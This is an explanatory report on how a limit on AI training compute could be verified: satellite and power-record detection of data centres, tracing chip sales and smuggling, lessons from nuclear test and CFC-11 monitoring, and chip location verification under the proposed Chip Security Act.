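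The other 54% is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. The 46% also does not measure how well a satellite search would work, because Epoch AI learned of most of the sites from news, company statements and permits. Epoch AI has good evidence that it can measure a site once someone has identified it, but much less evidence that it can find a site whose owner has not disclosed it.

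The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that ordinary satellite photographs are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, since even a very large one may look too generic. They are much better, it argues, for following construction at a known address and checking what owners say about it.

The study's first case is a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna, announced it in October 2024 and promised to have it running by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete. But a satellite image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and bare ground at the eastern end, and builders still seem to have been laying concrete in late May and June. The steelwork appeared to be nearing completion only around August. The study acknowledges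 that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", but by April the company had also moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

The second case is Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. Permits offered to xAI in 2024 covered 15 temporary gas turbines, but by April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35. After public complaints, the company began to dismantle the extra ones. It received approval for 15 permanent turbines in July, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Here monitoring led to a change in behaviour, partly because the rule concerned large outdoor objects that anyone could count in a picture.

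China publishes fewer permits, so researchers studying its data centres depend more on satellite images. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that has nearly identical three-storey buildings in three zones. The buildings in the northern zone have few cooling towers, while four finished buildings in the other two zones have dense rows of them. Cottier and Bye concluded that the northern buildings probably hold no powerful AI chips. If they are right, cooling equipment can sometimes distinguish AI data centres from others in satellite images, which Scher and Thiergart had thought unlikely, but no outsider has looked inside the buildings to check.

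The images also gave clues to which buildings were running. Water vapour was visible above at least one cooling tower, and some fans had coloured "ghosts" around them. These ghosts appear because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving blade shows up in a different place in each colour. By August 2026, three of the four buildings showed such signs.

Cottier and Bye estimated from the cooling equipment that the four buildings could support 286 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists only 170 megawatts in use, because the fourth building had not yet opened and the researchers also reduced each building's capacity to about 76%, the reported share of racks occupied in the Horinger area. Empty racks are not visible from above, so the researchers relied on this one local statistic to exclude about a quarter of the potential capacity.

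Cottier and Bye use Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the three working buildings hold about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre by computing capacity, has 14 times as much computing capacity but only five to six times as much IT power, because its chips are more efficient. If the Horinger buildings held chips as efficient as those in Memphis, the same cooling would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents, well above the top of the interval. Huawei's documents suggest that it used its own hardware, but an estimate for a secretive owner would depend heavily on knowing which chips were installed.

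It can also be unclear who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a second site in Inner Mongolia has 108,000 H100-equivalents, but says only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

### Why hidden sites may be the weakest point

The owners in these cases announced their sites, or at least made little effort to conceal them. Anyone enforcing a limit on AI training would also have to look for *hidden capacity*, meaning equipment outside the monitored facilities that could be used to break the limit. How much computing that would take depends on the *compute threshold*, the amount of computation or computing capacity above which the limit applies.

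In *How to Catch a GPU*, published in July 2026, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory divide enforcement into three sub-problems: ensuring that chips in monitored data centres are not used to break the rule, ensuring that all newly made chips go to monitored data centres, and finding existing undeclared chips. They argue that the search for undeclared chips will fail first as the threshold falls.

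Inspectors in a monitored data centre can check each chip and, if still unsure, have the power cut to the whole building. This works about as well for a hundred chips as for a hundred thousand, though it costs more as the rule covers more owners. New chips are also fairly easy to track because their production depends on two companies. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. A secret chip factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied. Undeclared chips, however, become harder to find as sites shrink, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are more ordinary buildings to confuse them with.

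Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect AI data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but it produces enough heat to need a cooling plant normally found on a much larger building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. The cooling equipment of a 1-megawatt site resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and a 100-kilowatt installation fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive cooling.

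The 10-megawatt figure rests largely on one project, an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer. The classifier identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one analysis cannot establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones. The figure may also be too optimistic for a national search, which would cover every building in a country and produce far more false alarms than Clymer's test on a sample of images. Epoch AI, which uses public sources as well as images, warns that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts.

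These limits assume that the owner is not trying to hide the data centre. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect one at the upper end to be difficult to conceal. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider the seabed an unlikely place for hidden capacity and find that satellites would be most likely to detect an underwater data centre during construction.

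### Electricity, sales records and informants

Electricity records can also help find data centres, because a data centre draws a large load that barely changes between day and night, unlike most offices and shops. Aluminium smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines have similar loads. *How to Catch a GPU* cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. American officials have identified 137 bitcoin and other cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 megawatts would add millions of ordinary businesses. A utility's records could therefore supply a list of places to inspect, but could not show which ones train AI.

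Analysts can still use published electricity statistics to estimate the maximum amount of computing a region could be hiding. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that internet data services in the city of Ulanqab used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, up 85.2% on a year earlier. That is an average of about 920 megawatts over the period's 4,344 hours. The VNET site there, with 221 megawatts of IT power, could account for only part of it, so an analyst would look for other large sites. However, the total also includes ordinary data centres. The city's statistics bureau also chose to publish it, and a state that wanted to hide a site could leave its electricity use out.

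Koopmanschap and Barten treat power records and satellite images as independent, so that one could catch a site that the other missed. This works for a building that looks ordinary but draws unusual power, but not for small sites. The cooling plant has to remove the same energy that the grid delivers, so a site that draws too little power to stand out in a utility's records usually has cooling equipment too small to stand out in satellite images.

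Sales records do not have this weakness, because a chip sale leaves the same paperwork however small the building the chips go to. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count, 4.5 million have no named owner. About 1.12 million of those went to China, and the other 3.36 million went to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown buyers. The size of that remainder partly reflects how researchers count the chips. The numbers come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which infers ownership from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, and describes its breakdown as neither definitive nor comprehensive. In April, Epoch AI (2026) removed about a million H100-equivalents from the "Other" category because it had failed to subtract chips belonging to Oracle. Even a perfect record of owners would not show where the chips are located.

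Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million or so chips that further tracing would miss as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The bound is very loose because a single site with a million modern chips would be larger than any known today, and its power supply alone would make it hard to hide. The chips could instead be split among a hundred sites of 10,000, each near the limit of what satellites can reliably detect.

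Smuggling tests how well sales records track chips when people try to evade them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025 despite American export controls, or about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these. To estimate the rest, the researchers assumed, among other things, that between 10% and 80% of diverted chips are detected, with a median of 25%. This was a guess informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Customs data may reveal more. A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found trade figures consistent with over $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia.

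These losses complicate the claim that detection fails first, because control over where new chips go has already failed on a large scale at today's thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten would reply that their proposed system would follow every chip from the factory to its final building, which export controls do not do. That is a fair answer, but nobody has yet run such a system.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a more hopeful estimate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, it calculates that the United States and China could together track down 98.5% of existing chips, partly from the customer records of Nvidia and TSMC. Of 20.2 million chips, the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000, enough for thirty clusters of 10,000. Under the plan, both governments would also audit the chip companies. A search would go much worse if either government were helping to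 hide the chips.

Informants can reveal a site that gives off no unusual heat, but the number of potential informants also depends on the site's size. In July 2025 some 3,000 people were working on the Stargate site in Abilene. If each person who knew of a secret project had a one in a thousand chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 95% among 3,000 people (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) and under 10% among 100. The real figure for a small project could be lower, because its managers can choose people they trust. Baker and colleagues suggest also asking the firms that supply data centres with other specialised components, which would add potential informants outside the project's own staff.

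### Cheaper training and scattered sites

How much a small hidden site matters depends on where the rule draws the line. The time a cluster needs for a training run is

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × share of peak speed achieved)

The draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above totals that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If the chips achieve 40% of their peak eight-bit speed, hidden clusters of different sizes would reach those totals in the following times:

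| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.5 days | 15 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 15 days | 5 months | 40 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 5 months | 4 years | 400 years |

If a satellite search reliably found every data centre above 10 megawatts, a violator using a smaller one would need at least four years to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ operations, which would give informants and inspectors time to find it. But a single container of chips could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ operations in five months.

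Better algorithms lower the limit, because developers need less computation each year to reach the same ability. If the requirement halved every year, a system that takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today would take 10,000 in a little over three years and 1,000 in under seven. Better chips add to the problem by fitting more computing into each megawatt. Tracking new chips would keep the hidden stock from growing, but the chips already hidden would become more dangerous as training required less computation.

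The most advanced training runs, by contrast, have moved to larger sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record computing capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record power capacity every ten months since mid-2024. Satellites are therefore becoming more useful for identifying who is trying to build the most capable system in the world, but less useful for enforcing a ban on any fixed level of ability, because each year more sites, including smaller ones, can reach that level.

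A developer could also divide one training run among many sites. In late 2025 Epoch AI's best guess was that companies would mostly keep training within single data centres for another two years, because those were growing fast enough and links between sites add points of failure. A violator might accept these drawbacks to avoid detection. Suppose it divides 100,000 H100-equivalents among twenty sites of 5,000, and monitors have an independent 10% chance of finding each site. They then have an 88% chance of finding at least one, which falls to 18% if the chance per site is 1%. Dividing the work therefore helps the violator avoid detection only if each small site is very hard to find. The violator would still have to obtain all 100,000 H100-equivalents, and more if the links between sites slowed the work, so sales records would be at least as useful for detecting twenty small sites as for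 detecting one large one.

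## Cheap sensors and networks that detect events

Sensors that record tremors, sounds or gases can detect an event without anyone knowing in advance where it will happen, because the signal travels to them. To find a hidden data centre, by contrast, inspectors have to examine one building after another. The number of sensors a network needs depends mostly on how far the signal travels and how faint it is when it arrives.

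Sensors, radios and storage have become much cheaper. In the early 1990s, car makers began to trigger airbags with silicon accelerometers (chips that measure changes in motion), which cost several dollars each. The accelerometer in a phone now costs well under a dollar. In 2014 the bank Goldman Sachs put the average price of a sensor at 60 cents, down from $1.30 ten years earlier, and estimated that sending data had become almost 40 times cheaper. Since about then, hobbyists have been able to buy a Wi-Fi radio with a small processor for a few dollars. A gigabyte of hard disk cost about ten dollars in 2000 and about two cents in the early 2020s. The worldwide network that monitors nuclear tests carries 36 gigabytes a day. Disks to hold a year of its data would have cost about $130,000 in 2000 and $260 in the early 2020s.

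A smartphone contains many of these parts. Google said in 2021 that more than three billion Android devices were active, and Physics World puts Android's share of the world's smartphones at 70%. Professional seismic stations cost tens of thousands of dollars to build. *Crowd-Funded Earthquake Early-Warning System* (2022) proposes turning old Android phones into seismometers for countries such as the Philippines and Indonesia, which cannot afford a conventional warning network.

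### The nuclear test network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. It has 187 signatories but is not in force, because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not. The CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, already runs the International Monitoring System that the treaty requires. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the finished system will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025 it had 293 certified stations.

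| Station type | Planned | Certified | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | 155 | tremors in the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | sound in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | air pressure waves too low to hear |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | radioactive particles, and at 40 sites radioactive gases |

Eleven stations are enough to monitor all the oceans because a layer of deep water traps low-frequency sound and carries it for thousands of kilometres. Six use underwater microphones, and the other five are seismic stations that record the tremor when the sound strikes land. An infrasound station has several pressure sensors spread over the ground, and the order in which a wave reaches them gives its direction.

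Seismologists first work out where a tremor began. An underground shock sends out fast pressure waves, which push and pull the rock along their path, and slower shear waves, which shake it sideways. In the Earth's crust these travel at about 6 and 3.5 kilometres a second, so each second between their arrivals at a station adds about 8.4 kilometres to the distance from the shock. A ten-second gap means the shock was about 84 kilometres away. Over longer distances the waves pass through deeper rock, which carries them faster, so seismologists use tables of travel times. Distances from three stations can then locate the shock. The deepest hole ever drilled is about 12 kilometres deep, so a shock from much further down must be natural.

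For a shallow shock, the shape of the waves helps distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, which produces strong pressure waves and weak shear waves, while an earthquake produces strong shear waves because two blocks of rock slide past each other. After an explosion, the ground at every station should first move away from the source, whereas an earthquake first pushes the ground away at some stations and pulls it towards the source at others. Explosions also produce weaker waves along the Earth's surface than earthquakes with equally strong pressure waves. All these tests are less reliable for small events, whose weaker waves disappear into background noise.

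None of these sensors can distinguish a nuclear explosion from a large chemical one. Confirming that a blast was nuclear requires detecting radioactive material. Filters can catch particles from a blast in the open air, but a deep underground test may release only gases such as xenon, which hardly react with rock and can seep out through cracks. Medical isotope factories and nuclear reactors also release radioactive xenon. The CTBTO has been measuring this changing background with movable detectors in Japan, and it uses wind models to trace where an air sample came from. Only 26 of the 40 planned gas detection systems were certified at the end of 2025.

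North Korea has given the system its main real test. CTBTO reports that it detected all six of the country's declared nuclear tests. The first and smallest, in October 2006, had a magnitude of 4.1, and 22 stations recorded it, although the network was far from complete. A common rule for explosions in hard rock is

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

which gives a yield of about 0.3 kilotons. The sixth test, in September 2017, had a magnitude of 6.1, which gives about 160 kilotons, more than ten times the Hiroshima bomb. These are rough figures, since the type of rock and the depth both matter. Most published estimates put the first test somewhat higher, though still under one kiloton. The system's designers had aimed to detect about one kiloton anywhere in the world, so it did better than they had planned.

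The evidence from gases was patchier. About two weeks after the 2006 test, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected xenon consistent with a release from North Korea. No station detected any after the 2009 test, and after the February 2013 test, detection took 55 days. North Korea announced its tests, so nobody had to depend on the xenon. If a state denied a test that left no detectable gas, the treaty would allow an inspection of the site, but only once it is in force.

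The network also needs constant repair, and cheap electronics do little to lower the cost of repairing a station on a remote island. The CTBTO supported maintenance or technical work at more than 130 stations in 2025 and warned that it could not keep running equipment past its useful life. Auxiliary seismic stations, which make up more than a third of the network, depend on their host countries for upkeep, and some poorer countries struggle to pay for it. The budget for 2026 and 2027 does not increase, even to match inflation.

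### Phones as seismometers

*Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis 2025) describes how Google detects earthquakes using the accelerometer that rotates a phone's screen when its owner tilts the phone. When a phone that is lying still detects a sudden tremor, it sends a signal and a rough location to Google's server, though phones can track their owners much more precisely. If many nearby phones report the same thing, the server estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude and alerts phones further away. These alerts can arrive before the shaking because data crosses a country in a fraction of a second, whereas shear waves take about 21 seconds to travel 75 kilometres.

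*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years and delivered alerts in 98 countries. By July 2025 it had detected more than 18,000 earthquakes and issued alerts for over 2,000. Up to March 2024 it had sent alerts for 1,279 events, of which three were false. Thunderstorms caused two of these, and a mass notification that made phones vibrate caused the third. In February 2025 it warned people in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro of an earthquake that had not happened, and Google suspended the alerts in Brazil.

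A simplified calculation shows how a hundred poor sensors can together be as reliable as a good one. Suppose each of 100 phones in a town has a 1% chance of a stray trigger in any ten seconds, because someone bumps a table, and only a 30% chance of triggering in a real earthquake. If the server issues an alert only if at least 15 phones trigger within the same ten seconds, it will miss about one earthquake in 6,000 and produce a false alarm from stray triggers alone less than once in two million years. But this assumes that the phones' errors are independent, and thunder can cause a false alert by shaking all the phones in a town at once.

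On 23 April 2025, a magnitude 6.2 earthquake under the Sea of Marmara, close to Istanbul, severely tested Google's phone-based earthquake alerts. There were two official seismic stations and 560 phones that triggered within 30 kilometres of its centre. Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, found that the phones detected the earthquake 5.3 seconds after it began, before the official stations recorded it, and that alerts went to more than 16 million users. (Google's account from the previous year gave 8.0 seconds and 11 million alerts.) Mousavi and colleagues calculate that 90% of people in the shaken area could have received a correct alert in time if they had an Android phone online.

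That figure covers the milder of two kinds of alert. About eight million people experienced moderate or stronger shaking, which should have set off a loud alert telling them to take cover. Only about 1% of them were in areas that received it, and it reached those areas 7 to 18 seconds after the stronger shaking. The system had estimated the magnitude at no more than 6.04, so it made the danger zone too small. In a voluntary survey of 67,056 people who received an alert, half said it had arrived before the shaking.

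Semafor's *Google harnesses Android to track earthquakes* (2025) notes that the network also underestimated the two major earthquakes in Turkey in 2023. During the first, which had a magnitude of 7.8, it sent fewer than 500 of the loud alerts. Google later changed the algorithm, and a rerun on the same data showed that the new version would have sent about ten million. More phones would not have fixed the error, because the server misinterpreted their readings.

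A phone network also needs enough people to take part. *Towards Global Earthquake Early Warning with the MyShake Smartphone Seismic Network* (2019) used simulations of an earlier network, built at Berkeley, and concluded that useful warnings would need about 0.1% of the population. That is easy to reach in a city but not in a desert or an ocean, and governments have usually tested nuclear weapons in empty places. Mousavi and colleagues say the Android system reliably detects earthquakes above magnitude 4.5, but North Korea's first nuclear test was smaller than that. Phones are therefore a poor substitute for a few sensitive instruments in quiet places when the event is small, distant and deliberate.

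### The banned gas CFC-11

Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, all countries agreed to stop producing chlorofluorocarbons by 2010. One of these gases, CFC-11, was used to make insulating foam. It stays in the air for over 50 years, long enough to spread around the world, so 13 remote stations can track the total amount in the air. Old foam still leaks CFC-11, but without new production, the leak should shrink and the concentration should fall faster each year.

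It didn't. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the concentration had fallen steadily by 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012 and then by only 1.0 in the two years to mid-2017. To turn this into emissions, they used models built on a simple balance:

emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + (amount in the air ÷ lifetime)

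In 2016 the air contained about 230 parts per trillion of CFC-11, or roughly 5.3 million tonnes. CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of 57.5 years, so about 92,000 tonnes broke down each year. The total was falling by only 23,000 tonnes a year, so emissions must have been about 69,000 tonnes a year. The study's model estimated emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2016, up from 54,000 before 2012.

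They then considered innocent explanations. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could account for up to half of the apparent rise, but not for the widening gap between the northern and southern hemispheres. For leaks from old foam to explain the rise, the share of the remaining stock that leaked would have had to double over 15 years, which they thought improbable. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, autumn air rich in CFC-11 had also begun to contain more of other industrial gases from eastern Asia. The researchers concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it, and published this in May 2018, about five years after emissions had begun to rise.

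Air samples could not identify a factory. UN Environment (2018) noted that, within weeks, the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency and the *New York Times* had pointed to eight factories in China. The group's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone killer gases* describes how its undercover investigators found companies using the gas to make foam.

In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the rise to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. They used stations in South Korea and Japan that sample the air many times a day. When a station recorded a burst of CFC-11, they ran models of the wind backwards to see where that air had been. One burst says little, but years of them from different wind directions gradually narrow down the source. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from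 the American agency that runs one of the monitoring networks, gives the amounts before, during and after the violation:

| Period | World (thousand tonnes a year) | Eastern China (thousand tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| about 2014–2017 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

China's government inspected 1,172 companies, according to China Daily. Cooling Post, a trade news site, reported that raids on two illegal plants in 2018 seized 29.9 tons of CFC-11. A surprise inspection in 2019 found that the company Minghe had bought and used 849.5 tons, and a court jailed its boss. From 2010 to mid-2018, before most of this, Chinese authorities had seized and destroyed 84 tons, about 1% of the extra gas that escaped from eastern China in a single later year. Domestic policing had missed almost all of the trade, even though its emissions were large enough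 to detect in Hawaii.

The discovery may not have caused the whole decline. Levels of related gases that factories release while making CFC-11 suggest that production in eastern China was already falling in 2017 and 2018, so part of the drop may have begun before the scientists went public. China had also been looking for illegal producers for years. Still, global emissions stayed high in 2018 and fell by about a quarter the next year, when enforcement was strongest.

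The source of much of the gas remains unknown. Eastern China accounts for 60% of the global decline by 2019, plus or minus 30 percentage points, and NOAA says gaps in the network prevented anyone from identifying the other sources. The United Nations ozone assessment of 2022, on NOAA's website, could not determine whether all the unexpected emissions had stopped. The illegal foam will also leak for decades, making any small new source harder to notice. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the UN weather agency's warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing.

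Several features made this violation unusually easy to deal with. CFC-11 has no natural source and reported production was close to zero, so a sustained rise was suspicious. Private companies appear to have broken the ban, and the Chinese government had little to lose by closing them. The five-year delay also did limited damage. NOAA expects the episode to add less than 2.5% to the ozone-depleting chlorine in the air from long-lived gases.

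### Signals from dangerous research

A nuclear test can send a signal across the planet, but testing comes late in a weapons programme and a state can skip it. The United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without testing its design, and South Africa built six bombs without a confirmed test. A test ban does more to prevent advanced designs, such as compact hydrogen bombs, because they are hard to trust without testing. Earlier steps in a programme release weaker signals. Plants that extract plutonium from used reactor fuel give off krypton-85, a radioactive gas that instruments downwind can measure, but the gas still in the air from decades of earlier releases makes a small plant hard to detect from far away. Centrifuges that enrich uranium leak so little that inspectors generally need to take samples on site.

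Pathogen research releases nothing comparable while it goes well, since secure laboratories are designed to contain the organism. The first signal outside may be sick people or traces in sewage. If infections double every three days and go unnoticed for a month, one case becomes about a thousand. The ozone layer could withstand a five-year delay in detection, but that would be far too long for an outbreak. Even a very fast sensor would detect the accident rather than the experiment that led to it.

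AI training produces no tremor or distinctive gas that would reach a distant station. The end of a training run doesn't produce a physical event either, since the result is a file that its owner can copy. People outside the company may first learn what a system can do when somebody uses it.

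## AI chips that report where they are and what they do

No distant sensor can record AI training, but the chips used for it can report on themselves. Manufacturers have already built some of the necessary functions into recent chips for commercial reasons. A bank that rents computers in somebody else's building, for example, may want proof that its data is going to a genuine chip with unaltered software. A regulator could use the same proof to check where a chip is and perhaps what it is computing, though engineers have made much more progress on location.

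### Measuring distance with a reply

*Location verification* is a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. GPS is poorly suited to this because its signals are too weak to pass through the walls of data centres and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favours measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message. This method is less precise than GPS but harder to fake.

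A server at a known address sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the message and the reply together can have covered at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server:

greatest distance = 200 km per millisecond × reply time ÷ 2

The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays. Each millisecond that the chip spends preparing its answer adds 100 kilometres to the limit. The formula applies only to signals that travel by fibre. Radio and laser links through air or space carry signals at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would conclude from a 10-millisecond reply only that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres.

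The delay in a chip's reply to a server can prove that the chip is nearby but not that it is far away, because an owner can slow a reply down but cannot make it travel faster than light. Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur checks a chip that should be in Malaysia. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,500 kilometres away. A reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds by fibre and nearly 17 by the fastest possible link, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules Shenzhen out. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from across the street on a congested connection.

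The method works less well close to a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a server there could show that a chip is outside China only if the chip's reply arrived in well under two milliseconds, which leaves the chip almost no time to prepare it.

Timing alone would show only that some machine near the server had answered. The chip proves its identity with a secret number, or key, that the manufacturer stored inside it. The server sends a new random number each time, so the owner cannot prepare answers in advance. The chip combines this number with the key to produce a digital signature, which the server checks against the manufacturer's records. An ordinary computer left behind in Malaysia could not produce the signature. It could only forward the random number to the real chip in Shenzhen, and the extra distance would measurably delay the reply.

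This protection fails if someone with physical access to the chip extracts the key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by physical peculiarities of its hardware instead. Their 2026 prototype recognised up to 100% of the chips it had already fingerprinted, but the tests were too small to show how often two chips among millions would be too similar to tell apart.

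The equipment is cheap by industry standards. Transformer cites estimates that updating the chips' firmware (built-in software) might cost under a million dollars, and that worldwide coverage would take 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used servers rented from Google, which suggests that regulators might not need to build their own.

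### Smuggling and the Chip Security Act

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting them. By 3 December 2026 he had changed his position, telling a Senate committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

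*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a deal in which more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace likely routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through third countries. US prosecutors are also examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, helped smuggle them to China. Megaspeed denies doing so.

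American officials have hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Such a device can expose a single route, but it stops being useful once someone finds it or separates it from the chips.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. The revised version would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether somebody has diverted them illegally. The Commerce Department would decide which mechanisms qualify. The options include on-site audits, statements by the companies involved and timed replies from the chips.

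The revision also gave companies more time. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blogger who claims no legal expertise but quotes the text at length, compares the two versions:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Companies report failed checks and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
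| Government finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
| Government orders stronger mechanisms | mandatory if appropriate | optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

Under the later version, stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until four years after enactment, if at all. Rehman also objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits but not random ones, although an owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. Another optional clause would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory, partly because inspectors could use it to verify compliance with a future treaty.

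The choice of mechanism probably matters more than the deadline, since a company's statement is only as reliable as the company. Researchers at CSET compared five kinds of check (physical inspections, chips sent in by post, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation) on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. His team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and smuggling patterns. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any of them. The team still recommends inspections as a follow-up, because someone has to visit the building when a chip stops replying.

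In July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach the act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. China objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026), and negotiators from both chambers then worked on a common text. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the chip measures on the day of Huang's hearing (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

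The common text came out on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it would require businesses to track their chips and that the House might vote on it that week. A day later, The Business Times reported in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) that Congress was on course to pass it within days. If it becomes law in December with the March version's deadlines, exported chips will need a security mechanism by December 2027.

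### Feasibility and trust

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, said that Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm Foster's account. As a co-sponsor of the act, Foster has an interest in making it look practical.

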